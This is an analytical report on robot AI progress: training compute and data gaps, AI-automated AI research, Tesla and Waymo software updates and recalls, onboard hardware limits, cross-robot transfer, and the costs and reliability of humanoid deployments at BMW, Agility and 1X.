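Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the largest manipulation models use about 1% as much training computation as frontier AI models. It compared a trend line fitted to 14 leading robot models with one fitted to the largest AI models in general. Individual robot models can use a much smaller share. By Epoch's estimates, training π0.5 took 6.1×10²² FLOP, while training xAI's Grok 4 took 5×10²⁶, about 8,000 times as much.

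The robot figures include the training of any language or image models that the robot models build on. The robot-specific training is usually much smaller. The estimates are rough, and Epoch left out several models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate their training well enough.

Many of the strongest manipulation models come from companies that also build much larger AI models, so access to chips probably isn't what limits their robotics models. Epoch suspects that scarce data, and perhaps hardware, keeps developers from using more computing power effectively. If those limits eased, developers could quickly increase the computing power they use.

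But more computing power would not help much without the data. The prediction error that Zholus and colleagues measured was already close to E, the error that more computing power can't remove. They trained repeatedly on the same recordings and expect further progress to require more varied data.

Epoch's comparison also predates GPT-6 Astra. Epoch counts all the compute used to train any parameters that affect a robot's actions, so by its rule a robot arm steered by Astra already has a frontier model's training compute. The gap remains for the small, fast policies that run on the robots themselves.

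### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the data shortage comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025), by a roboticist at Berkeley. According to the paper, a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train large vision-language models. The largest teleoperation dataset reported at the time contained about one year of recordings, which a group of robots and operators had collected in a little under a year. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

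The estimate assumes that robots need as much data as chatbots, which nobody has established. It also assumes that collection continues at the 2025 rate, but the rate has already changed. Xiaomi's recordings total more than 11 years, and Figure's app collects about 1,800 years of video per year. At that pace, collecting 100,000 years of video would take about 56 years.

Most of this would not satisfy Goldberg, because he wants video paired with the commands that moved a robot. He doubts that researchers will be able to recover precise finger movements from ordinary video in the foreseeable future. He is also sceptical of simulation for manipulation, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. But Figure's gains from videos of people suggest that imprecise data helps a lot with handling toys, towels and bedding, though it may help much less with fitting pegs into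 holes.

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work now and letting them collect data on the job. Conventional engineering, such as geometric planning and well-understood controllers, would make up for what the learned policies can't yet do. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that have sorted over 100 million packages. This dataset is far larger than the teleoperation set but covers only a narrow range of work.

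Other roboticists disagree about whether the remedy is to collect more data or to rely on conventional engineering. The Robot Report describes a companion article in which researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich summarise this debate.

In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) accept that robot data is scarce but try to avoid retraining for every new task. In their system, Astra turns a few demonstrations into a reusable skill, checks that it works and stores it in a library, without changing the underlying models. The system succeeded in 99.9% of trials on a standard set of simulated tasks and 92.4% when the researchers altered the conditions. They also hypothesize that errors on future tasks will fall as a power of the robot's useful experience, but they have not yet fitted the constants.

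General AI models might bypass the data problem more completely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) observes that new frontier models have rarely led directly to better robot models. Robotics companies use small vision-language models to recognise objects and interpret instructions, and these are already good enough. But above some threshold of capability, a frontier model might control robots itself or greatly improve how developers train them. Scaling laws fitted to robot models would then underestimate future progress.

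The essay appeared in August 2026, about two weeks before Astra. Astra's result in Robocurve's block-and-bowl test looks like the kind of break the essay describes, although the test covers only one easy task.

### AI research that feeds on itself

The largest proposed jump would come from AI systems that improve AI. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, considers what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI researchers. A company could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Even if the chips stayed the same, these automated researchers would improve AI software, which would make the next ones better or cheaper to run, and those would improve the software even faster.

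The main obstacle to this is that easy improvements run out. As a simplification, suppose each doubling of the total research done so far doubles the quality of AI software r times. If r is above 1, the better software more than compensates for the harder problems, and progress accelerates. If r is 1.2, for example, each doubling of total research takes about 13% less time than the last, while if r is 0.8, each takes about 15% longer and progress slows.

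Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language-model software has doubled about every six months. They chose a value between an estimate of eight months for training models and one of about four months for running them. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1. This is uncertain because new abilities are hard to measure, and nobody knows whether returns will stay the same once AI does the research.

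The loop could also slow because a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments, and because training a new model can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms would speed up experiments and training. If they are right, AI could become far more capable within months, without any single breakthrough.

Robot software also has to work on physical objects, which makes progress harder. Success in simulation may not carry over to a real robot, as in ENPIRE's block task. Real tests can run only as fast as the robot moves. To be 95% confident that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At one minute per attempt, that would take one robot 50 hours.

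A company with 1,000 robots could do the same test in three minutes, so physical testing need not add years for short tasks. Improvement is harder to speed up this way, because each round depends on the results of the last. Some faults, like the flexing circuit board in Agility's robots, also appear only after months of use. But a very capable AI might need few tests, since people can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine within hours. How much physical testing slows the loop depends mostly on how much an AI can learn from each trial.

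AI does a growing share of AI research but so far does not run the whole process on its own. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" the same month for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the intern completed successfully needed human intervention.

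There is less independent evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents work on questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A self-sustaining loop should eventually make Epoch's Capabilities Index rise faster, but as of September 2026 the index was still rising at about the same rate as in the previous two years.

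## Machines that are updated after they are sold

Self-driving cars are the closest real example of one software update reaching many machines. Tesla can replace the driving software in millions of cars that people already own, and Waymo can do the same for every driverless taxi in its fleet. Both companies distribute new software much faster than they expand driving without a person at the wheel.

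### Tesla's driving software

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), an investigation file from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, covers an estimated 3.2 million cars with FSD, up from 2.4 million when NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024.

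These cars can't all run the same software. About four million Teslas have an older onboard computer, Hardware 3 (HW3), according to a German blog post, *Tesla FSD v14 Lite für HW3*. That is more than NHTSA's total, presumably because it includes cars outside the US and cars whose owners never bought FSD. Newer cars have Hardware 4 (HW4).

| FSD version | Cars with HW4 | Cars with HW3 |
|---|---|---|
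| v12 | Moved on to later versions | Stuck on v12.6 from early 2025 |
| v14 | From October 2025 | Reduced "Lite" version, June to October 2026 |
| v15 | First customers from 21 November 2026 | Nothing announced |

The main obstacle for HW3 is memory bandwidth, the amount of data a computer can read from memory each second. A large neural network has to read its parameters every time it runs, so each run takes at least

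t = S / B

where S is the size of the network in gigabytes and B is the bandwidth in gigabytes per second. HW3 has about 12.5% of HW4's bandwidth according to Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, and about 15% according to Elon Musk. A network that only just keeps up with traffic on HW4 would therefore take roughly seven or eight times too long on HW3.

Tesla got around this with distillation, which means training a smaller network to copy the behaviour of a larger one. *特斯拉确认：HW3版Model S/X即将迎来FSD V14 Lite* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that early testers received v14 Lite in June 2026 and that Tesla then opened it to other owners of HW3 Model 3s and Model Ys. Schock's *FSD v14 Lite erreicht erstmals das alte Tesla Model S/X* (2026) reports that older Model S and Model X cars received it in October, but without the new parking functions. These cars got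 a reduced v14 a year after HW4 cars got the full version, and about five weeks before v15 came out.

The new software may be causing problems on some of the old computers. *Tesla FSD v14 Lite eski araçları zorluyor* (Küstür, 2026) reports growing complaints of overheating and computer failures after the update. We can't calculate a failure rate from complaints, and some of these computers, which are up to seven years old, would have failed anyway.

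No software update will make Tesla's HW3 cars driverless. Tesla sold the Full Self-Driving (FSD) package for $8,000 to $15,000 on the promise that the hardware was good enough for full autonomy, but Musk now says that HW3 "simply does not have the capability". Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Rises Premarket* says owners can trade the car in or eventually have a new computer, cameras and wiring fitted. Replacing four million cars would take nearly two and a half years of Tesla's output at its 2025 rate of 1.64 million deliveries. Robot makers who promise that their current hardware will be good enough for future software could be wrong in the same way.

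### How much Tesla's updates have improved its cars

Tesla advertises v15 as a very large jump. In its release notes, Tesla claims that a new vision network improved the "critical intervention rate" by 25 times (Teslarati, *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins*, 2026). An intervention is when the driver takes over. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or given the baseline. A Tesla engineer wrote that v15 is 25 times safer than v14 across the fleet, and that the difference shows up only over millions of miles.

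Musk has also said that v15 has roughly ten times as many parameters as v14. techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* treats this figure with caution because Tesla has not published the counts. The bandwidth formula implies that a network ten times the size would take ten times as long to run on the same computer. If the figure is right, either v14 left most of HW4 idle, or v15 uses only part of its network at a time or stores its parameters more compactly.

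Tesla's own collision figures cover 12 months and were published in October.

Tesla reported one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD on, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver and one per 2.0 million for Teslas that people drove themselves with safety features on. The comparison with manually driven Teslas is fairer, and it reduces FSD's advantage from nine times to three. The FSD figure still describes a person and software driving together, and drivers may switch FSD off in difficult places. Nobody outside Tesla has audited the numbers. They also combine several versions of the software, so they don't show the effect of any one update.

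Regulators' records describe failures but don't give a failure rate for each software version. NHTSA's visibility investigation concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. Tesla told the agency that a later update might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had sent out that update or which cars had it. The agency also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

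A separate investigation covers complaints that cars using FSD ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Ott (2026) reports 62 such complaints in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) used partly redacted federal records to report further deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

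Even if v15 is 25 times safer, somebody still has to watch the road, so it saves the owner little work. Tesla's own robotaxis operate without a driver, and they ran v15 for months before customers got it. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that there are about 1,000 of these robotaxis, or one for every 3,200 FSD-equipped Teslas covered by the visibility investigation. To drive alone, customers' cars would have to join Tesla's fleet management and stay within approved areas. Elluswamy expects the first customers' cars to drive alone around the second quarter of 2027.

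### Waymo's expansion

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, owns all its driverless taxis and can copy its software to any number of them, yet it opens its service city by city. It began offering driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas with the service by September 2026, three of which opened on the same day.

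Waymo's fleet had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, six years after the public launch. Unnamed sources told Semafor that Waymo wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). To reach that number, it would have to double its fleet in ten weeks.

Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in state data that Waymo's rides in California rose by 50% in a year, to 1.53 million in September 2026. In August, the state approved an expansion from five counties to 18, but Waymo said it would open the new areas gradually. The approval therefore did not produce a matching jump in rides.

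More driving doesn't always mean more useful work either. Between the second and third quarters, Waymo's miles in California rose by 18% while its rides fell by 3%. Cars had no passenger for 47.9% of the miles, which added hours to the output formula but no tasks. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, or that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new areas.

The cars also still need some human help. Waymo's remote staff assisted them 161,824 times that quarter, or about once every 200 miles. Remote assistance grew in line with miles driven, so sending out more cars with the same software would require more staff.

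Waymo reported 201 collisions in the quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data. California counts any contact, however minor, so this figure can't be compared with Tesla's count of major collisions. The rate fell while the fleet grew, which is encouraging, but the data don't show how much of the improvement came from software.

### Staged release, rollback and recalls

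In a staged release, a developer sends an update to a few machines first and to the rest only if no serious problem appears. Tesla released v15 to its robotaxis, then to a first wave of customers, and plans a wide release in December. If something goes wrong, the developer can roll back the update by reinstalling the previous version. This works only if that version is safe and still compatible with the machine, and it can't repair anything the machine has already broken.

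Staged release catches common faults much better than rare ones. Suppose the old software has one major collision per 6 million miles. To be 95% confident that new software is no worse, the developer needs about 18 million miles without a major collision. A thousand cars that each use the software for 1,000 miles a month would take 18 months to reach that total. A million cars would take about half a day, but any fault would then already be on all of them. Developers therefore also look for near misses and interventions, which occur more often than crashes.

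A US safety recall can consist entirely of a software change, so the cars never have to visit a garage. A company can restrict what its fleet does within hours, but repairing the underlying weakness takes longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that detected possible floodwater on a 40 mph road in April 2026, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 affected cars away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding. It was still developing the final fix when it filed the report in May.

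Another recall followed within weeks. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the sequence:

- 19 May: Waymo restricted freeway driving.
- 8 June: Its safety board decided on a recall.
- 16 June: It began updating the cars.
- 25 June: It began to resume freeway driving.
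- 29 June: All its cars capable of driverless operation had the new software.

Waymo took four weeks to find the cause and prepare the fix, then two weeks to install it. According to Hubbard, Waymo returned to freeways at the end of July, so regular passengers may have waited longer than the recall report implies. Weekly rides in California averaged about 9% below June's level in July and August, then rose sharply in September.

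Seven copies of one program are much more likely than seven human drivers to make the same unusual mistake in one area on one day, because the copies respond to similar situations in similar ways. If a warehouse has 100 robots that each fail on one day in 100, and the failures are independent, about one robot is out of action on a typical day. If the failures all come from one shared fault, every robot may work for 99 days and then stop on the hundredth. The average output is the same in both cases, but with a shared fault the warehouse needs a way to replace all its robots for a day.

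A recall doesn't guarantee that the fix works. Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, because the system did not do enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA then opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked. Waymo had reached its sixth recall by June 2026, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). Earlier recalls involved school buses and low-speed collisions with gates and chains. Robots in homes and factories will also face unusual situations, and a factory may have to repeat safety checks before it accepts new software.

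### Whether the software fits on the robot

Robot makers face the same problem as Tesla did with HW3. NVIDIA lists the memory that most of the policies on its RoboLab leaderboard need:

| Policy | Parameters | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3.3 billion | More than 8 GB |
| Cosmic | About 350 million | 10 GB |
| BiMind v0.5 | 8 billion | About 32 GB |
| Praxis-1 | 27.3 billion | About 70 GB |
| DreamZero | 14 billion | 160 GB, on two processors |

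The two leading entries list no memory figure.

Many robots use Nvidia's Jetson computers, whose memory ranges from 8 GB or less in the smallest current versions to 128 GB in the largest. The operating system and cameras share this memory with the policy. A small Jetson would struggle to hold even π0.5, while the largest could hold everything in the table except DreamZero. Two robots with equally good arms could therefore benefit very differently from the same update.

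The policy has to run quickly as well as fit into memory. If each parameter takes two bytes, π0.5 occupies about 6.6 GB and Praxis-1 about 55 GB. On a computer that reads 200 GB a second from memory, one pass through the network would take at least 0.03 seconds for π0.5 and 0.27 seconds for Praxis-1. Some policies need several passes to choose a movement. Producing a short run of movements at once helps, but the robot then reacts late if something slips.

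Developers can shrink a model by distillation, as Tesla did, or by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the size to a quarter, usually with some loss of accuracy.

New robots will have more computing power for future updates. The production version of Atlas uses Nvidia chips, and Musk says that Tesla's next computer, AI5, will go into Optimus while its cars keep the current one. Some robots may also be easier to upgrade than cars. The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors* reports that owners can replace any of Atlas's limbs in under five minutes. If makers design the computer to be as easy to replace, owners could upgrade it without sending the robot back to the factory.

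### Running the model remotely

A robot with a small computer could send its camera images to a larger computer elsewhere and receive commands back. The delay is the time to send the images, run the model and return the commands. A gripper moving at 8 cm a second, AMP1's average in RoboLab, travels 1.6 cm during a delay of 0.2 seconds. That hardly matters when the gripper is dropping an onion into a bowl, but it could ruin an attempt to insert a peg. At half a metre a second, the gripper would travel 10 cm in the same time.

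The robot also depends on the connection. A service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes a month. During an outage, a humanoid needs enough onboard software to stay upright and put down whatever it is carrying. A failure at the data centre would stop every robot that relied on it, even if their local networks were working.

Remote computing also moves part of the hardware requirement from the robots to remote processors. Running DreamZero for 10,000 robots would take 20,000 processors with 80 GB of memory each, unless the robots could share them. If each robot needed the model only a tenth of the time, sharing might cut this to about 2,000, plus spares for busy periods. A company could rent processors much faster than it could build robots, but extending an update that needed them to more robots would add computing costs.

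Waymo's arrangement avoids most of these problems. Its cars drive themselves and receive remote help only occasionally, so a short delay does less harm. Robots could similarly run a small policy on board and query a larger model when they get stuck.

### Why an update for one body may not work on another

Even a robot with plenty of memory may not be able to use a policy that developers trained for a different body. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, define the embodiment gap as the gap between something that robots can share, such as a model or data, and its use on a particular robot. Their survey covers robots that handle objects. It divides the remaining work into four stages:

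1. **Connecting plans to skills.** A plan to open a drawer is useless if the robot has no skill for pulling a handle.
2. **Matching the controls.** The same output can produce a different speed or distance on another robot, so engineers have to align the model with the controller and cameras.
3. **Handling contact.** A gripper with a different shape or surface may let an object slip, or press too hard, even if the arm follows the right path.
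4. **Stopping and recovering.** The robot has to stop safely when something fails, then try again or get back to a state from which it can continue.

A movement that is easy for one arm may be out of reach for a shorter arm, or make a longer one hit something. Lifting a cup with two fingers requires a different grasp from lifting it with five. Touch data is also hard to share, because the same signal can come from a different kind of contact when the sensors are in different places.

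Knowledge transfers more easily between different kinds of machine when it is less tied to physical movement. Tesla says its cars, robotaxis and Optimus humanoid share the vision network in v15. A car and a humanoid can both benefit from recognising a dog, but steering commands are no use to a robot hand. An improvement in vision could therefore reach several kinds of machine at once, while an improvement in dexterity would need more work on each.

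Three of the researchers sorted 21 systems or groups of methods by what they share and where most of the remaining work lies. They put none in the stage for safety and recovery. Domae and colleagues conclude that robot foundation model research has not yet made stopping and recovering a central goal, so the empty stage doesn't mean these problems are solved. The sorting involved a lot of judgement, since all three agreed on where the work remained for only 10 of the 21.

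Published success rates usually leave this work out. A results table would look the same whether a policy reached 90% success on a new robot after an hour of calibration or after a month of collecting data. Domae and colleagues want developers to report how much new data they collected, how often they adjusted the robot and how often a person had to stop it. With those figures, readers could tell whether a model like LAP, which works to some degree on unfamiliar bodies, could be extended to new robots through an ordinary update or would need a separate engineering project for each one.

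### How many machines one update could reach

An update can reach nearly all of a fleet if one company controls it and the machines have similar hardware. Waymo did this in two weeks. Updates reach a smaller share of a larger, older fleet. Tesla, for example, left cars with HW3 computers on old software for more than a year.

The share of robots that an update reaches also depends on how many companies make them. In an invented example, 100,000 robots of all makes could use a better learned policy, and one company made 10,000 of them. The total excludes most industrial robots, which run scripts and have no learned policy to replace. If 60% of the company's robots have suitable hardware and 90% of those are connected, its update reaches 5,400 robots, which is more than half of its own but only 5.4% of the total. If four other makers of the same size adapted the policy to their own robots,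 it could reach 27%, but adapting it would take time.

A new version of a general AI model in a data centre could reach robots faster, because several makers could switch to it on the day it came out. Only robots that already had a suitable connection could use it, and mostly for jobs where some delay is acceptable. Each maker would still have to check that its robot stopped and recovered safely under the new model.

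Given today's mix of robot bodies and computers, a single overnight update could plausibly reach most of one maker's recent, connected robots, but only a small minority of all robots in use. If a few standard designs came to dominate the market, one update could reach a larger share of robots, and a bad update could stop more of them.

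## From a working demonstration to daily work

Updating thousands of robots is useful only if they have work to do. So far, robots have done far more kinds of work in demonstrations than in daily business.

### How close robots are to 14 kinds of work

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated how close autonomous robots were to doing 14 tasks commercially. For each task, they considered whichever robot did it best, humanoid or not.

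| Level | What robots have shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills, with severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the rubbish |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the skills, with reasonable reliability | Sort packages on a conveyor; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
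| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Transport a person inside a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Pick and place varied items; navigate underwater |

Ten of the 14 tasks were still at one of the three laboratory levels. Three of the other four mostly involve moving from place to place, which requires less precision than handling objects. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. The fourth, picking up varied items, works commercially because a warehouse owner can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot.

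Rivière and Denain think that poor transfer of skills holds robots back more than slowness. A robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner time, but nobody wants to retrain a robot every time they buy new pans. Physical Intelligence's robot can open a lockbox and a door with a key, but probably only the ones it practised on. If a factory needs only one such movement, a conventional scripted machine will usually do it better.

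The ratings depend heavily on how the survey defines each task. DYNA's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Folding towels alone might have earned a "production" rating, but the survey's task also includes trousers, sweaters and sheets. The battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. The cable task is still rated two levels below a pilot because no robot has tried it inside a cramped PC case.

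No result since February clearly moves a task up a level. Figure's trials in 30 unfamiliar homes are stronger evidence than anything in the survey that robots can transfer bed-making, tidying and towel folding to new settings. But they were tests rather than paid work, and the robots failed 44% of them. Tidying a bedroom could move up to pilot deployment once robots do it regularly for real households.

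### Warehouse arms

Amazon's Vulcan is the survey's main example of a robot arm in daily use. It can pick and stow items as different as a book and a bag of sweets. According to Rivière and Denain, it does each operation at close to a person's speed. It works in an area that people don't enter and can move only a short way in any direction, so better software would not let it help elsewhere in the building.

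Their other example, Boston Dynamics' Stretch, unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. It costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, and an employee has to bring it to the right place before it can start.

Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots like these succeed more than 99% of the time, and perhaps as much as 99.9%. An arm handling 300 items an hour would need help three times an hour at 99%, but only about once every three hours at 99.9%. The survey doesn't report the number of interventions or the cost per item for either robot.

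### Figure 02 at BMW

The best-documented humanoid pilot took place in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure 02 robots took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. BMW Group reports that the Figure robots moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours and helped build over 30,000 cars. The pilot used two robots, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025).

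Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists the requirements for the robot's job. The robot had to place three parts per cycle, each to within 5 millimetres, and finish the cycle within 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. Figure also wanted more than 99% of cycles to be correct and no human interventions in a shift.

The second target is much harder than the first. A robot can complete about 430 cycles in a ten-hour shift, so one that only just reached 99% would still load parts incorrectly about four times. It would have to correct all of those mistakes itself to avoid an intervention. Figure published these targets but did not report whether the robots met them. It mentions logging interventions, so there were presumably some.

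The published totals also suggest how fast the robots worked. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make about 30,000 cycles, or one per car. At 84 seconds each, those cycles would take 700 hours, but the robots logged 1,250, or about 150 seconds per cycle. The extra time may include early testing, waiting for the line or slow loading. A person who kept up with the line could have done the same work in about four months of 40-hour weeks. The pilot showed that a humanoid could do a real factory job, but it replaced little labour.

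The forearm was the most common point of hardware failure. It had to fit three joints and their electronics into a tight, hot space. A software update could not have fixed this, so for the Figure 03 the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist.

BMW says the move from the laboratory to the production line went faster than it expected, but it had chosen the job carefully. The body shop was already highly automated, its staff were used to new machines, and transport robots already brought most of the parts. According to Market Business News, BMW also put up extra safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage.

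After an earlier trial of the robots, BMW Group said that none remained at the plant and that it had no timetable for bringing them back. They have since returned, and the Figure 03 is now due to start a different job there. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka describes the job as picking unsorted parts out of large containers and arranging them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs. This will be a much harder test of transfer than loading the same three metal sheets. But the new robot also has touch sensors and palm cameras, so even a good result wouldn't show what new software alone could have done for a Figure 02.

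### Digit's 65,000 hours

Digit, made by Agility Robotics, has been in commercial use longer. The company reports more than 65,000 hours of operation over nearly three years, for customers including the logistics company GXO, the parts maker Schaeffler, Amazon and Toyota's Canadian plants. Ten robots working 40-hour weeks would take about three years to reach that total.

Most of the work has been moving totes, the plastic boxes that hold goods in a warehouse. At a GXO site near Atlanta, Agility's Digit robots moved 100,000 totes with about 98% accuracy "while on-task". About one tote in 50 went wrong, and the figure excludes time when the robots were not working. Agility's software records uptime and the average time between incidents, but the company included neither number in its announcement.

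Agility counts nine customer sites, but most are probably small or still in trials. *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*, from the market-research vendor New Market Pitch, finds verified intensive use at only two, the GXO warehouse and a Schaeffler factory where the Digit robot has worked eight-hour shifts since early 2025. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) applies a stricter test and finds one deployment confirmed by the customer. It also reports that Agility has three robots at its flagship customer.

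The company's accounts also suggest that customers have paid very little for most of those 65,000 hours. Agility had revenue of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). About 64% of that revenue came from related parties, and more than half reportedly came from five robots that one of Agility's investors bought (da Costa, *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street*). In the first half of 2026, revenue was $174,362 and Agility sold no robots (Nexithon Technologies).

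Agility also advertises more than $300 million in orders for its next robot, Digit 5. GeekWire found in the fine print that this is a three-year contract with one unnamed customer for 1,000 robots, and that it depends on Agility meeting certain milestones.

Digit 5, which Agility announced in September 2026, shows what customers found lacking after three years with the older robot:

- The legs are stronger, so it can repeatedly lift 50 pounds (22.7 kg), 40% more than before.
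- The battery runs for 90 minutes and charges in nine.
- Owners can swap the gripper for other tools.
- New sensors and a separate safety controller should let it work near people without barriers.

The old robot ran for two minutes per minute of charging, which allows at most 16 hours of work a day. The new ratio of ten to one allows nearly 22. Agility has good reason to emphasize hardware when launching a new robot, and it also plans to train Digit 5 for more kinds of work. But three of the four changes are purely mechanical or electrical, and the fourth needs new sensors as well as software, so an update could not bring them to the Digits already in use. Agility expects Digit 5 to be generally available by the end of 2027.

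### What an hour of Digit costs

Agility plans to rent out Digit 5 for about $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus a one-time $25,000 deployment fee. In *Agility Robotics*, the venture investor Sankar (2026) calculates that the monthly rent comes to about $49 an hour if the robot works a single shift five days a week. A warehouse worker costs an employer about $24 to $28 an hour. The robot becomes competitive at roughly 330 hours a month, or two shifts.

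This assumes that the robot works as fast as a person. If it doesn't, it needs more hours to do the same work. The break-even point is

hours per month = monthly rent / (hourly wage × speed)

With a wage of $26 and no deployment fee, the results are:

| Digit's speed (person = 1) | Hours per month to break even |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 327 |
| 0.8 | 409 |
| 0.5 | 654 |
| 0.3 | 1,090 |

At 20 hours a day, Digit 5 could work about 600 hours a month. At half a person's speed, that would not be enough to break even, and at 0.3 times a person's speed, it would need more hours than there are in a month. Speed therefore matters more for rented robots than the survey's ranking suggests. If a software update doubled the robot's speed from half a person's to a person's, it would go from losing money at 20 hours a day to breaking even with two shifts a day.

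The customer also needs enough work for two shifts. Sankar points out that Agility can build a robot that works 20 hours a day and still have it end up in warehouses that run one shift in February.

### A home robot with a person on call

1X instead supplies a human operator for the tasks its humanoid robot, NEO, can't yet do. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, NEO does basic chores by itself. For anything else, the owner books a session with a 1X employee, who controls the robot from the United States with a virtual-reality headset. The owner has to let the operator in each time, and lights on the robot's head change colour while someone is connected. The session also provides training data, so the robot should need less help next time.

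Owners can mark rooms as off limits to protect their privacy, but then NEO can't clean them on its own either.

NEO is slow even when a person controls it. In an early press test, the operator needed more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold each piece of clothing. NEO also nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. At Binder's figure of $30 an hour, the operator's time costs a dollar per garment.

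The $499 monthly subscription could not pay for much remote work. At the same wage, it would cover less than 17 hours a month, or about 33 minutes a day, even if none of it went towards the robot. If 10,000 homes each used an hour a day, 1X would need 1,250 operators on eight-hour shifts. An update that let NEO do more by itself would immediately reduce this labour in every home. Few other robot makers have such a direct incentive to improve their software.

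How much NEO can do alone is less clear. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that NEO probably can't handle tasks longer than about 30 seconds on its own. 1X has since announced much more general abilities, but has not backed them with results from customers' homes. The first robots from the factory it opened in April went to its own laboratory and to internal home tests, with customer deliveries planned for later in the year (1X, 2026). In July, 1X presented new hands with touch sensing and force control. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) judged the hardware impressive but thought NEO still needed reliable autonomy for everyday chores.

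### Fitting a robot into a workplace

Before a robot can do a day's work in a factory or warehouse, the owner and supplier usually have to go through six steps:

1. They survey the site. They choose a job, measure how quickly people do it, and check the floors, lighting, wireless coverage and the routes that people and forklifts take.
2. They change the layout. This may mean moving racks, adding charging points and putting up barriers, or fixing the position where parts arrive.
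3. They link the robot to other systems. A warehouse robot has to know which tote to move next, and a conveyor has to know when the tote has arrived. Agility's fleet software connects to warehouse-management systems for this purpose.
4. They assess the risks. They list the ways the robot could hurt somebody, reduce those risks and test the result.
5. They train the robot and the staff. The robot may need recordings of the particular job, and workers have to learn how to restart it, work beside it and stop it in an emergency.
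6. They maintain it. Somebody has to replace worn parts, recalibrate cameras and keep a spare robot ready, or do the job by hand during a breakdown.

BMW assesses a robot on paper, tests it on real BMW tasks in the maker's laboratory and tries it briefly in a plant before starting a pilot. At its Leipzig plant, a wheeled humanoid called AEON had its first trial in December 2025, with a second planned from April 2026 and a pilot in the summer. Even at a company with plenty of robotics experience, the pilot is due to start at least half a year after the first trial. BMW also found that it had to involve its IT, safety, production and logistics departments early.

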